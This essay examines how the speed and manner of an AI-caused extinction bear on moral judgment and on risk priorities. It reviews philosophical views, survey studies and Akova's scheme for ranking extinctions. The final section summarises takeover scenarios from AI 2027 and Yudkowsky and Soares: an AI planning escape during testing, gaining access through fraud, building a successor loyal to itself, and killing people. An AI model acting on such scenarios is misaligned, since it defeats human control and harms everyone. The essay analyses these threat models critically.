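# How the manner and duration of an AI catastrophe bear on risk priorities

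## Extinction as a moment and as a process

Existential risk researchers study how human history could end early or go permanently wrong. Their subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. They usually compare these dangers by how likely each is to end in human extinction or something comparably final. They less often ask how long a catastrophe would take, how many people would die and when, and whether anyone could still reverse it, though two disasters with the same outcome can be very different to live through.

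### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Most later writers start from the definition in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if its bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord keeps only the part about potential, since extinction destroys that too. In a conference talk, Ord (2019) described three ways this could happen: humanity could die out, civilization could collapse so completely that nobody ever rebuilds it, or a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world. In the last two cases people go on living, perhaps for a very long time, but cannot recover the futures they might have had.

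Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, goes through the possible definitions and finds extinction alone too narrow, because it leaves out the ruined world and the enslaved one. Extinction would also have to be premature to count, since the heat death of the universe will finish humanity off eventually whatever anyone does. Greaves leans toward a definition by expected value, that is, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Let V be the value of the whole future. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

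E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here E(V) is the expected value as things stand, E_C(V) is the expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large (Greaves suggests 90 percent and would accept 50), so C has to destroy most of the expected value that such an extinction would destroy.

These versions differ at the edges. At their core an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

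Worries about AI usually begin with misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system need not be hostile. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the example of a highly capable system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and kills people because their survival plays no part in its aims. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders think such outcomes are highly unlikely.

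Arguing about a danger like this requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could come about, which people can use to decide what to guard against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sketches a general one. A hazardous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild enough. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could cause severe harm falls far short of showing that it could kill everyone.

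"Risk" has several meanings too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Comparing dangers requires the fourth. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so each consultation carries a risk of $5,000.

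### How the instantaneous picture took hold

Although risk is probability times severity, the severity of existential risks has mostly been studied less than their probability, because writers tend to treat it as a constant. In his talk, for example, Ord said "The stakes are similar, but some risks are much more likely than others", and ranked the risks by likelihood. He put all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century and those from emerging technology at roughly one in six, which he compared to Russian roulette, where everything happens at one pull of the trigger. He also listed the immediate toll on the living as one of five reasons to care about existential catastrophe, and mentioned other grounds for choosing what to work on, such as tractability, but his ranking does not take the toll into account.

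In *The Precipice*, the book that followed in 2020, Ord made the moment part of the concept of existential catastrophe. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in sum, and calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh takes this to suggest that AI catastrophes come as sudden cataclysms, and distinguishes such "decisive" risks from an "accumulative" type, in which smaller harms build up until a shock causes society to collapse.

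That reading goes a little further than Ord's words, because a moment can settle humanity's fate without killing anybody. Under a permanent tyranny, for example, the decisive moment is the day the regime becomes unshakeable, and its subjects may live on for generations. Ord's wording does exclude a catastrophe made up of many events, none of them decisive. Calling the decisive moment the "catastrophe" also makes the years after it look like mere aftermath, even if nearly everyone dies during them.

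The most vivid version of extinction as a moment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". This is a comparison of deadliness, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of timing. The essay also treats any survival as success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", alignment being the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend. Yudkowsky's reason is that nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone, so the first dangerous attempt has to succeed. By that standard, extinction is the same failure whether it takes a second or twenty years.

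Bostrom's classification of existential risks also presented AI catastrophe as sudden. It had four groups, and "badly programmed superintelligence" was among the "bangs", the relatively sudden disasters. Gradual decline was among the "whimpers", a group Bostrom reserved for civilizations that have already developed beyond the human stage. Bostrom also separated existential risks from "endurable" ones, based only on the eventual outcome. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

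Instantaneous extinction is more defensible as a benchmark. Greaves's formula compares every event with immediate, painless extinction because doing so isolates the value of the lost future. The formula still counts suffering, since pain on the way to C lowers E_C(V) like any other loss. But Greaves observes that people who class an event as an existential catastrophe are thinking primarily of its effects on the whole of the future, rather than of the harm in the event itself, large as it is.

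This led to the habit of summing up AI risk in one number, the probability of doom or "p(doom)". ÓhÉigeartaigh's review similarly keeps, as far as possible, to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" A single probability is convenient and lets people see at a glance that they disagree, but it can also hide disagreement. If two researchers both answer 10 percent, one may be thinking of a catastrophe that takes a single morning and the other of half a century of decay.

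### The endpoint and the process

The endpoint of a catastrophe is the lasting state in which it ends, and the process is everything people live through between its start and that endpoint. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never again steer their own future. Six features describe the process reasonably well: speed, warning, deaths, suffering, the sides in the conflict, and how long people have to reverse the outcome.

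Speed is how long a catastrophe takes from start to endpoint. Warning is the time people have to act before the harm arrives, and speed does not determine it. An asteroid strike would do its worst damage quickly, yet astronomers might see it coming years ahead. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they have worked out the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometer across. A slow decline can give less usable warning if nobody recognizes it, or if half the world denies it.

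Catastrophes can differ in when people die as well as in how many die. One could kill half of humanity in a week and the rest over decades, or kill hardly anyone until the end. Even in a full extinction, the last deaths may come long after the disaster begins. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, to cause extinction a disaster would have to reach virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. If the survivors could eat but could not have children, the last of them might die of old age.

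A death toll does not measure suffering, since a quick death and a slow one add the same amount to it. Greaves tests the definitions with an extreme case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If the number of people is large enough, the loss of expected value equals that from extinction, though no lasting bad state follows. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and is inclined to exclude it by requiring that the loss be permanent. This requirement is a sensible way to keep attention on more likely dangers, but it also means that no amount of suffering makes an event existential unless something permanent comes with it.

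The sides in the conflict matter because they determine who might help whom. An AI system could fight a united humanity, states could fight each other while AI systems serve both sides, a government could turn AI on its own people, or there could be no fighting.

The chance of reversing a catastrophe usually shrinks rather than disappearing all at once. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing, and argues that its arrival is still an existential catastrophe, because a slim chance of escape does not change what has happened to humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a low chance of recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. They also distinguish duration from recoverability, since a collapse can last for centuries and still end in recovery.

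### Losing control and losing lives

The speed of a catastrophe can mean how long it takes for people to lose control of their future or how long it takes for them to die, and writers often confuse the two.

Greaves's Secret lock-in case describes a sudden loss of control that most people never discover. A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent from the outset. Only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else organizes a resistance and hopes, rationally given what they can see, to win within their lifetimes.

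The reverse is just as possible. Suppose that over forty years governments and companies hand farming, power supply and defense to AI systems, one sensible step at a time, until nobody can take back control. Then the systems fail, or turn on people, and nearly everyone dies within a month. The deaths are sudden, but they follow a slow loss of control that people could have reversed for most of those forty years. Another possibility, gradual disempowerment, involves no wave of deaths. People slowly lose influence over an economy, culture and state that go on working without them.

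In Yudkowsky's essay, the AI prepares in secret, so humanity has lost the contest some time before anyone dies, although his image seems to make both durations last one second.

Monitoring an AI system or keeping the means to shut it down helps only while people still have control, whereas food stocks and shelters can help as long as people are alive to use them. Calling a catastrophe "fast" without specifying whether people would lose control quickly or die quickly leaves it unclear which of these measures would come too late.

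### Two catastrophes with the same odds

Imagine two catastrophes, each with a 2 percent chance of ending in human extinction this century.

In the one-day catastrophe, a misaligned AI system that nobody suspected prepares for months and then kills every human within a day. Most people never learn what is killing them. Nobody has time to take sides, and after the first death, nothing anyone does could change the outcome.

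In the fifteen-year catastrophe, a misaligned AI system seizes the factories and power stations of one continent. Other governments quarrel over whether to fight it or bargain with it, and two of them go to war with each other. Famine kills more people than the fighting. By the fourth year, half of humanity is dead. Until about the ninth year, a joint effort could still shut the system down, but nobody manages to organize one. The last survivors die in the fifteenth year.

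A list of p(doom) estimates doesn't distinguish between these two catastrophes, even if the fifteen-year one is worse. The severity of each is the sum of L, the loss of everything that would have come after, and H, the harm to the people who live through the process. The risk is then p × (L + H), where p is the probability of the catastrophe. Since p and L are equal in both cases, the risks can differ only in H, and how much H matters depends on a moral dispute about L. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so only H counts. On the further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of what is lost once nobody is left, and L may be so large that H adds little by comparison.

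It is also unclear which way H points. The fifteen-year catastrophe contains far more fear, hunger and grief than the one-day case, but also more life. If eight billion people died at an even rate over the fifteen years, they would live an average of seven and a half years longer, a total of 60 billion extra years of life. The long catastrophe could be better or worse than the short one, depending on what those years are like.

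Preparation may also reduce extinction risk more in the fifteen-year catastrophe than in the one-day catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability that a catastrophe occurs and humanity reaches an existential endpoint as p_cat × (1 − Q), where p_cat is the chance that the catastrophe happens and Q is the chance of avoiding every such endpoint if it does. Suppose the one-day catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of starting and Q is zero, while the fifteen-year catastrophe has a 4 percent chance of starting and Q is 50 percent. The overall risk of extinction is 2 percent in each case. If better preparation raised Q in the long case to 60 percent, that risk would fall to 1.6 percent, even though the catastrophe would be just as likely to start. Preparation could not achieve a comparable reduction in the one-day case unless someone could first make the catastrophe slower or less complete.

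Measures of this kind are partial mitigation, which makes a catastrophe slower, smaller, less painful or easier to recover from without preventing it. Some would increase a society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Others might leave Q unchanged and still spare many people from hunger or war before the end. The value of that relief depends on the weight given to H, so nobody can fully settle how much to prepare without taking some position on whether the process matters.

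## Whether the way humanity dies out matters morally

Almost everyone would agree that an AI system killing all of humanity would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted their answers by separating Going Extinct, the process in which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterward. Torres compares them to dying and being dead. Some people fear a painful death but do not mind nonexistence, while others would dread nonexistence even if dying were painless.

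### Three views of extinction

Torres starts from a "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Equivalence views hold that it would be bad only for these reasons. On these views, extinction would have the highest possible death toll, but it would raise no moral problem that a smaller disaster does not also raise.

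Further-loss views also count the losses that come with Being Extinct. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than humanity's continued existence. Most of them still accept the consensus view and reject killing. The South African philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a net harm to the person born, would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children.

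Torres draws the disagreement as a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. The horizontal axis is the share of humanity that has died, and the vertical axis is how bad the catastrophe is. Up to 100 percent, the line is the same for all three views and rises in proportion to the deaths. At 100 percent, the equivalence theorist's line levels off because nobody remains who could suffer from humanity's absence, and the pro-extinctionist's line falls. The further-loss theorist's line jumps straight up, perhaps by a few inches if they think the loss is moderate, or by miles if they think it is enormous.

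The graph counts only deaths, so the one-day and fifteen-year catastrophes would reach the same height at 100 percent, although an equivalence theorist also cares about suffering and could judge one far worse than the other. The graph also puts the jump at the last death, when humanity may have lost its future well before then. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species range from 150 to 40,000 people. If only a few dozen scattered survivors remained, a further-loss theorist would already have to count most of the loss, and in a slow catastrophe the last death might come decades later.

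### The case for a further loss

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick found nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everybody refused to have children. Nobody in his example dies early or suffers violence, so if he is right, Being Extinct must be bad in itself.

Derek Parfit's comparison, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has had more influence. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million more. If only deaths count, the gap between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the gap between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to find the first gap larger, but he held that the second was much larger,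 because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second war would end human history.

This argument assumes that the 80 million survivors could recover. If they were certain to die out within a century, the two wars would differ by little more than that century of life. So even someone who gives almost no weight to suffering has a reason to care how a catastrophe unfolds, because only some catastrophes leave survivors who can rebuild.

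Beckstead, Singer and Wage took the same view in 2013. They wrote that the worst thing about human extinction is that there would be no future generations. Billions of people would probably die painfully, but they called this "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". Their example is the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists believe brought early humans close to extinction. If it had killed them all, some 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives would never have followed. They argue that the suffering the eruption caused would have been trivial compared with that loss.

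The example is persuasive partly because the 100 billion include everyone who reads it. Readers already exist and are glad they do, whereas the people whom a future extinction would prevent from existing are only possible people. Beckstead and colleagues go on to discuss an objection based on this difference. Objectors argue that if someone never exists, there is nobody for whom that could be bad, so creating people cannot benefit them.

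They reply that existence can certainly be bad for someone, as when a woman knowingly conceives a child who will have several painful diseases and die very young. If existence could harm people but never benefit them, every birth would carry some risk of harm with no possible benefit, and having children would be wrong. Benatar accepts that conclusion, but most people don't, so they should grant that a good life benefits the person who lives it.

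The reply omits the benefits that children bring to their parents and others, which an objector could set against the risk. It also does not show that the absence of a possible person is a loss, since someone could accept that existence benefits those who get it and still think that nobody is worse off when a happy person is never born. But the example of the sick child makes it hard to claim that the lives of people who do not yet exist are irrelevant to whether to create them.

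Some further-loss views do not depend on counting lives. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes recent theorists who think the reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the value of humanity itself, in addition to the welfare of future people. Torres surveys several ideas of this kind. Some writers would regret the projects humanity left unfinished, such as a complete science of the universe. Hans Jonas thought that morality would vanish with the only beings known to be capable of responsibility. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that songs, jokes and friendships would end with the people who take part in them.

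A person who mainly wants music and science to continue may think their disappearance would be about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, or half as bad. The harm done during the catastrophe would then be a large part of the total. That harm becomes negligible only if we also assume that the future would be enormous and very good.

### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

An outcome can be bad without anyone having acted wrongly. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks when causing human extinction would be wrong. She considers four possible reasons it might be: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to people now alive, and traumatize them. She tests each reason against contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles no one could reasonably reject.

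On this theory, a person can reject a principle only by pointing to what it would do to somebody. That includes people who would die or live in terror, but not the unborn, who will never exist if humanity ends, or civilization, which is not a person. The only reasons that count are therefore pain, death and psychological trauma. If a principle allowed extinction without imposing anything harmful on living people against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

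Critics of this argument deny that contractualism has to ignore possible people, who they think could have a claim to exist. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if all living people agreed to end humanity, doing so would wrong the forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less morally worthwhile. Contractualists could then point to people who really existed and might object. The objection may not apply equally to all forebears, though. Parents who went hungry to feed their children had particular children in mind, and those children lived. A scientist or soldier who worked for humanity's distant future would have a stronger complaint, if the dead can have complaints at all.

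On Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, the wrongness of human extinction depends almost entirely on how it happens. An AI that tortured people before killing them would do a greater wrong than one that killed them in their sleep, but neither would wrong the generations that were never born. Preventing extinction still matters under contractualism, because any realistic AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who had every reason to object.

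### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Torres applies the three views to several imagined endings. In the first, a superintelligent AI attacks people with lethal drones or synthetic pathogens while it sabotages farming, finance and government. Equivalence theorists would call this the worst catastrophe possible, since no other could kill more people. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks people underestimate such a disaster because they cannot feel the difference between large numbers. To counter this, Torres suggests splitting a million deaths into ten groups of 100,000 and thinking of each in turn. Torres adds that knowing the end was near would cause suffering that ordinary disasters do not.

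Further-loss theorists would count all this harm and also the loss of the future. But Torres points out that some of them, such as Greaves and William MacAskill, define "human" broadly enough to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even nonbiological ones. If the AI counted as such a descendant, the murder of eight billion people would not be human extinction. Almost everything bad about it would then be in the process, even on a further-loss view. Torres sets this possibility aside by assuming that the AI has no moral value of its own.

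Pro-extinctionists would mostly condemn the killing and try to prevent it, but would also think the world was better once everyone was dead. This raises the question of why they would not welcome the killing on balance if the improvement were large enough. Many answer that nobody may cause extinction by violating people's rights or autonomy, a rule the graph does not show.

How people die can also affect what is left afterward. According to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, someone who thinks wild animals suffer more than they flourish might welcome the end of all life on Earth. The same person could deplore an extinction that killed only humans, if only humans might someday relieve that suffering. An AI that dismantled the biosphere and an AI that released a human disease would both leave no people, but the disease would leave wild animals alive.

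In another case, the AI kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists, who count both suffering and early death, disagree about this case because they disagree about what is bad about death. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death does not harm the person who dies, since that person no longer exists. An equivalence theorist who agrees would find neither suffering nor harm in this case, and so would not consider the end of humanity bad. Anti-Epicureans believe that even a painless death harms people, most obviously by taking away the years they would have had. If eight billion people had an average of forty good years left, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total.

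The same disagreement affects how to compare fast and slow catastrophes. An anti-Epicurean counts the extra years of life in the fifteen-year catastrophe in its favor if they are worth living. An Epicurean does not think an earlier death deprives anyone of anything, and will look mainly at the hunger and fear that the slow catastrophe brings. Two people who both hold that only the process matters can therefore disagree about which process is worse. Whatever they thought of Epicurus, further-loss theorists would usually condemn the instant killing because of the lost future, and contractualists because nobody had consented. But a strict Epicurean contractualist would have trouble saying what complaint the victims had.

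In the third case, the AI persuades everyone that Benatar is right that having children is wrong. Births stop, and the last people die of old age about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in this if the AI used honest arguments and forced nobody. Pro-extinctionists would call it very good. Further-loss theorists would call it a colossal tragedy. They would consider it less bad than a massacre, but many would say only slightly, since humanity loses its future either way.

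The third case may not be harmless once its details are filled in. An AI that could persuade eight billion people not to have children could probably persuade them of almost anything, and they might be unable to tell a sound argument from skilled manipulation. The last generation would also grow old with no younger people to look after them. Benatar himself thinks their lives might be so miserable that it could be right to have some more children and shrink the population gradually. An equivalence theorist would have to count that misery even if everyone had freely chosen not to have children.

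### Vilaça's objections

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replied to Torres with three complaints, one of which is about scholarship. Torres had written that philosophers lack a robust framework for judging extinction and that bioethicists have not examined the subject adequately. Vilaça answers that Torres never shows this, reviews few texts, and claims a "consensus" on a controversial question after calling the same claim the "default view" in earlier work. Vilaça searched Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework" and got 259 results, most of which Torres does not discuss.

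A count of search results is weak evidence of how many of those texts deal with the badness of extinction, and Vilaça concedes that not all of them may be relevant. The complaint weakens Torres's claim to be filling a gap more than it weakens the distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Vilaça also calls the overview of three positions potentially useful, but says the criteria for treating these as the main ones are unclear. The three do cover every possibility in one respect, since Being Extinct must be neutral, bad or good compared with humanity's survival. But they don't distinguish degrees of badness or goodness, and they have no obvious place for a wrong done to people who are already dead.

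Another complaint is that Torres imagines a superintelligence without giving evidence that one could exist or behave as described. Vilaça worries about "charismatic" threats, vivid dangers that draw attention away from others with more evidence behind them. But Torres's question is how bad such an event would be if it happened, which one can ask without thinking it likely, and Torres is openly skeptical of predictions of AI doom. The complaint becomes serious when someone uses the answer to decide where money should go, because then the likelihood matters as much as the badness.

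Vilaça's last complaint is that Torres, in a footnote, applied the label "digital eugenics" to a paper Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. The paper was about whether people facing certain extinction should create artificial successors to carry on some of humanity's value. Vilaça says it never proposed replacing biological humans by choice. If Vilaça describes the paper accurately, the label is unfair, but this has no bearing on whether the process of extinction matters.

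### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said yes. They then asked larger groups to compare three outcomes, adapted from Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible.

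Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the latter.

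They randomly assigned other participants to altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. They ran all five versions with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and ran two of them with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

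| Percentage finding extinction uniquely bad | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People killed, no prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras killed | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People made sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Excellent future promised to survivors | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about most people, but not about those who work on or support the cause he helped to inspire. Schubert and colleagues conclude that members of the public focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra results and the British sterilization results fit this explanation. In the American sample, the difference between killing and sterilization was too small to rule out chance.

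A low score does not mean that someone holds an equivalence view. Let D be the badness of killing everyone now alive and L the badness of losing the future. If badness rises in step with deaths, the first gap is 0.8D and the second is 0.2D + L, so the second is larger only when

L > 0.6D

A person who thinks the loss of the future (L) is half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive (D) holds a further-loss view, but will choose the first gap, as an equivalence theorist would. With Parfit's original 99 percent, L would have to exceed 0.98D for the second gap to be larger. The 77 percent of British participants who chose the first gap in the unprompted version therefore include an unknown number who care about the future, but not enough for it to outweigh billions of deaths.

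The experiments also don't show that people would favor the further-loss view if they thought harder. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which Schubert and colleagues consider suggestive. But the reminder directed people's attention to the long term, and no matching version asked them to dwell on the suffering. The promise of an excellent future went further by removing any doubt about whether survivors would recover and whether their descendants would be happy. The responses to it show that many people can value a wonderful future very highly, but not how they would value the uncertain one they actually expect.

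The same paper replicated its main British result in American and Oxford samples. More recently, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, but not the comparison between 80 and 100 percent. In two American samples, 69 and 66 percent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next century, as did 70 percent in a Chinese sample. Between 21 and 27 percent of each sample thought it would be neither good nor bad.

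Participants in this study also thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. That combination fits a moderate further-loss view better than a pure version of either theory. In a separate paper, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. They take this as a sign that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake, beyond the welfare of the people in it.

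### Ranking extinctions by how they happen

If the process matters, one might try to rank possible extinctions by it. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, proposes five components for judging an extinction process:

- Suffering: how much people suffer, and how that suffering is distributed.
- Consent: whether the people affected agreed to the extinction.
- Design: whether somebody intended the extinction or it was a by-product of something else.
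- Legitimacy: whether those who decided on it had the right to decide.
- Reversibility: whether humanity can come back.

Akova applies these components to ten scenarios. Extinction is irreversible in all but one, a planned hibernation from which everyone eventually wakes. The ratings on the other four components follow.

| Akova's scenario | Consent | Legitimacy | Design | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
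| Misaligned AI takes over weapons of mass destruction and kills everyone by accident | No | No | No | High |
| Democracies stumble into a nuclear war | No | Mixed | No | High |
| An asteroid hits the Earth | No | Not applicable | No | High |
| The last few people choose sterilization, which later kills them painfully | Mixed | Yes | Yes | High |
| The last few people choose sterilization, which works as planned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
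| The last few people choose sterilization, which later kills them painlessly | Mixed | Yes | Yes | None |
| A small elite kills everyone with a painless gas | No | No | Yes | None |
| People in a ruined environment agree to die painlessly together | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Everyone chooses to move into a blissful digital world | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Everyone hibernates for 100,000 years to outlast a pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

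Akova concludes that preventing worse scenarios should take priority over preventing milder ones and should get more resources. Misaligned AI does badly on all five components, so preventing it would seem to rank near the top.

The components help identify differences that a death toll doesn't show. The elite's gas attack, for example, causes no suffering, but few people would think it acceptable, partly because it lacks consent and legitimacy. Consent also complicates the further-loss view. Akova argues that stopping people from choosing extinction would be paternalistic because it overrides what they have explicitly asked for. A further-loss theorist could answer that paternalism means overriding people for their own good, while this would be done for the sake of future generations. That answer depends on whether people who might never exist can have interests that count.

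The table has problems as a way of ranking scenarios. It gives the painless mass death and the move to a digital paradise the same rating on every component, though the first ends all experience and the second may continue it in a happier form. Design does not count consistently for or against a scenario. Careful planning can spare people pain when they agree to end humanity, but it seems to make things worse when an elite kills everyone on purpose. Reversibility arguably describes the endpoint more than the process, and Akova acknowledges that some people would not count the hibernation as extinction.

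The rule about resources leaves out how likely each scenario is. Misaligned AI and an asteroid impact get the same ratings except for legitimacy, which cannot apply to an asteroid. Yet Beckstead and colleagues put the chance of an asteroid strike large enough to cause extinction this century at about one in a million, while Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. Ord's figure includes catastrophes in which people survive, and many researchers think it is too high, but even an estimate a thousand times smaller would make an AI catastrophe about a hundred times as likely as the asteroid strike.

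Akova's rule also leaves out tractability, or how much good extra effort would do. Suppose a violent extinction has a badness score of 3 and a painless one a score of 2. The same budget could lower the chance of the violent extinction by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of the painless one by 0.3 points. Preventing the violent extinction would then avert an expected 0.003 units of badness, and preventing the painless one 0.006, so the money should go to preventing the painless one. Akova's conclusion holds when probability and tractability are equal, but they rarely are for real dangers.

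The process and the endpoint also may not belong in one total. Akova adds the condition "if we believe they can be combined", but does not defend it. The formula p × (L + H), where L is the lost future and H is the harm during the catastrophe, relies on the same assumption. If both belong on one scale, Akova's claim that the process can "radically alter" the total is true when H is large compared with L, as on an equivalence view, where L is zero. But if L is a thousand times H, even a painless process would reduce the total by only about 0.1%. Akova sets aside the value of extinction itself, and so cannot say how often the process would make a radical difference.

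Some people would reject the common scale. They might hold that no amount of comfort could compensate for the end of humanity, or that torturing people is impermissible even to save a vast future. Others might think that consent changes the value of the endpoint as well as the process, so that an empty world is less of a loss if its last inhabitants freely chose to be the last than if they were massacred. L would then differ between the two cases, and it would be a mistake to calculate the value of the lost future once and add each catastrophe's harms to it.

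## How quickly a sudden AI takeover could kill people

In a sudden takeover, misaligned AI seizes decisive power within a short time. It would first have to become capable enough, then get access to computers, money and people, and secure its power against anyone who might stop it. In most accounts, it would also have to learn to run the economy without human workers before it could kill them without harming itself. The killing could be the shortest stage, so the time people have to react depends mainly on how long the earlier stages last.

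Two scenarios from 2025 describe the whole sequence in detail. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and colleagues imagine an American company, OpenBrain, racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Everybody dies in the "race" ending, one of the two they wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide gives the book's timeline chapter by chapter.

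| Stage | *AI 2027*, race ending | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining capability | From expert programmer in March 2027 to superintelligence in December 2027 | Sable plans its escape during a 16-hour test and becomes superintelligent three years later |
| Gaining access | Autumn 2027, through the trust of company and government | The first few months, through theft and fraud |
| Securing power | Late 2027 to 2029 | The first half-year, then a pandemic |
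| Replacing human labor | 2028 to early 2030 | From about two years in, as robots take over from the dead |
| Killing people | Most within hours, in mid-2030 | A tenth of humanity in the pandemic's first six months, the last survivors after superintelligence |

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task. In *AI 2027*, most people die about two and a half years after the last month in which humanity could plausibly have kept control. In the book, about 800 million people are dead roughly two years before Sable becomes superintelligent.

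These dates are weak evidence of how long such events would take. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that their story isn't a prediction and that each added detail makes a path less likely, even if the detail is plausible. They think the ending is easier to foresee than the route. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. The timelines are more useful for showing what each group of writers thinks would hold an AI back.

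### Gaining capability

The pace of this stage depends on how much AI can speed up AI research. In the scenario, by September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed, but algorithms improve only about 50 times faster because the copies must share limited computing power for their experiments.

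An AI that wants to become more capable also has to keep its goals while it changes. Sable needs three years to solve this problem, because further training would alter what it wants and it doesn't yet understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Agent-4 solves the same problem in about two months by building a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Much of the difference between the two timelines comes from different assumptions about how hard it would be for an AI to align its successor, and nobody has good evidence for either assumption.

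Yudkowsky and Soares don't think three years is the most likely figure. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario from the plausible ones. The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone almost straight from the first test to superintelligence, but they worried that readers would find this less believable.

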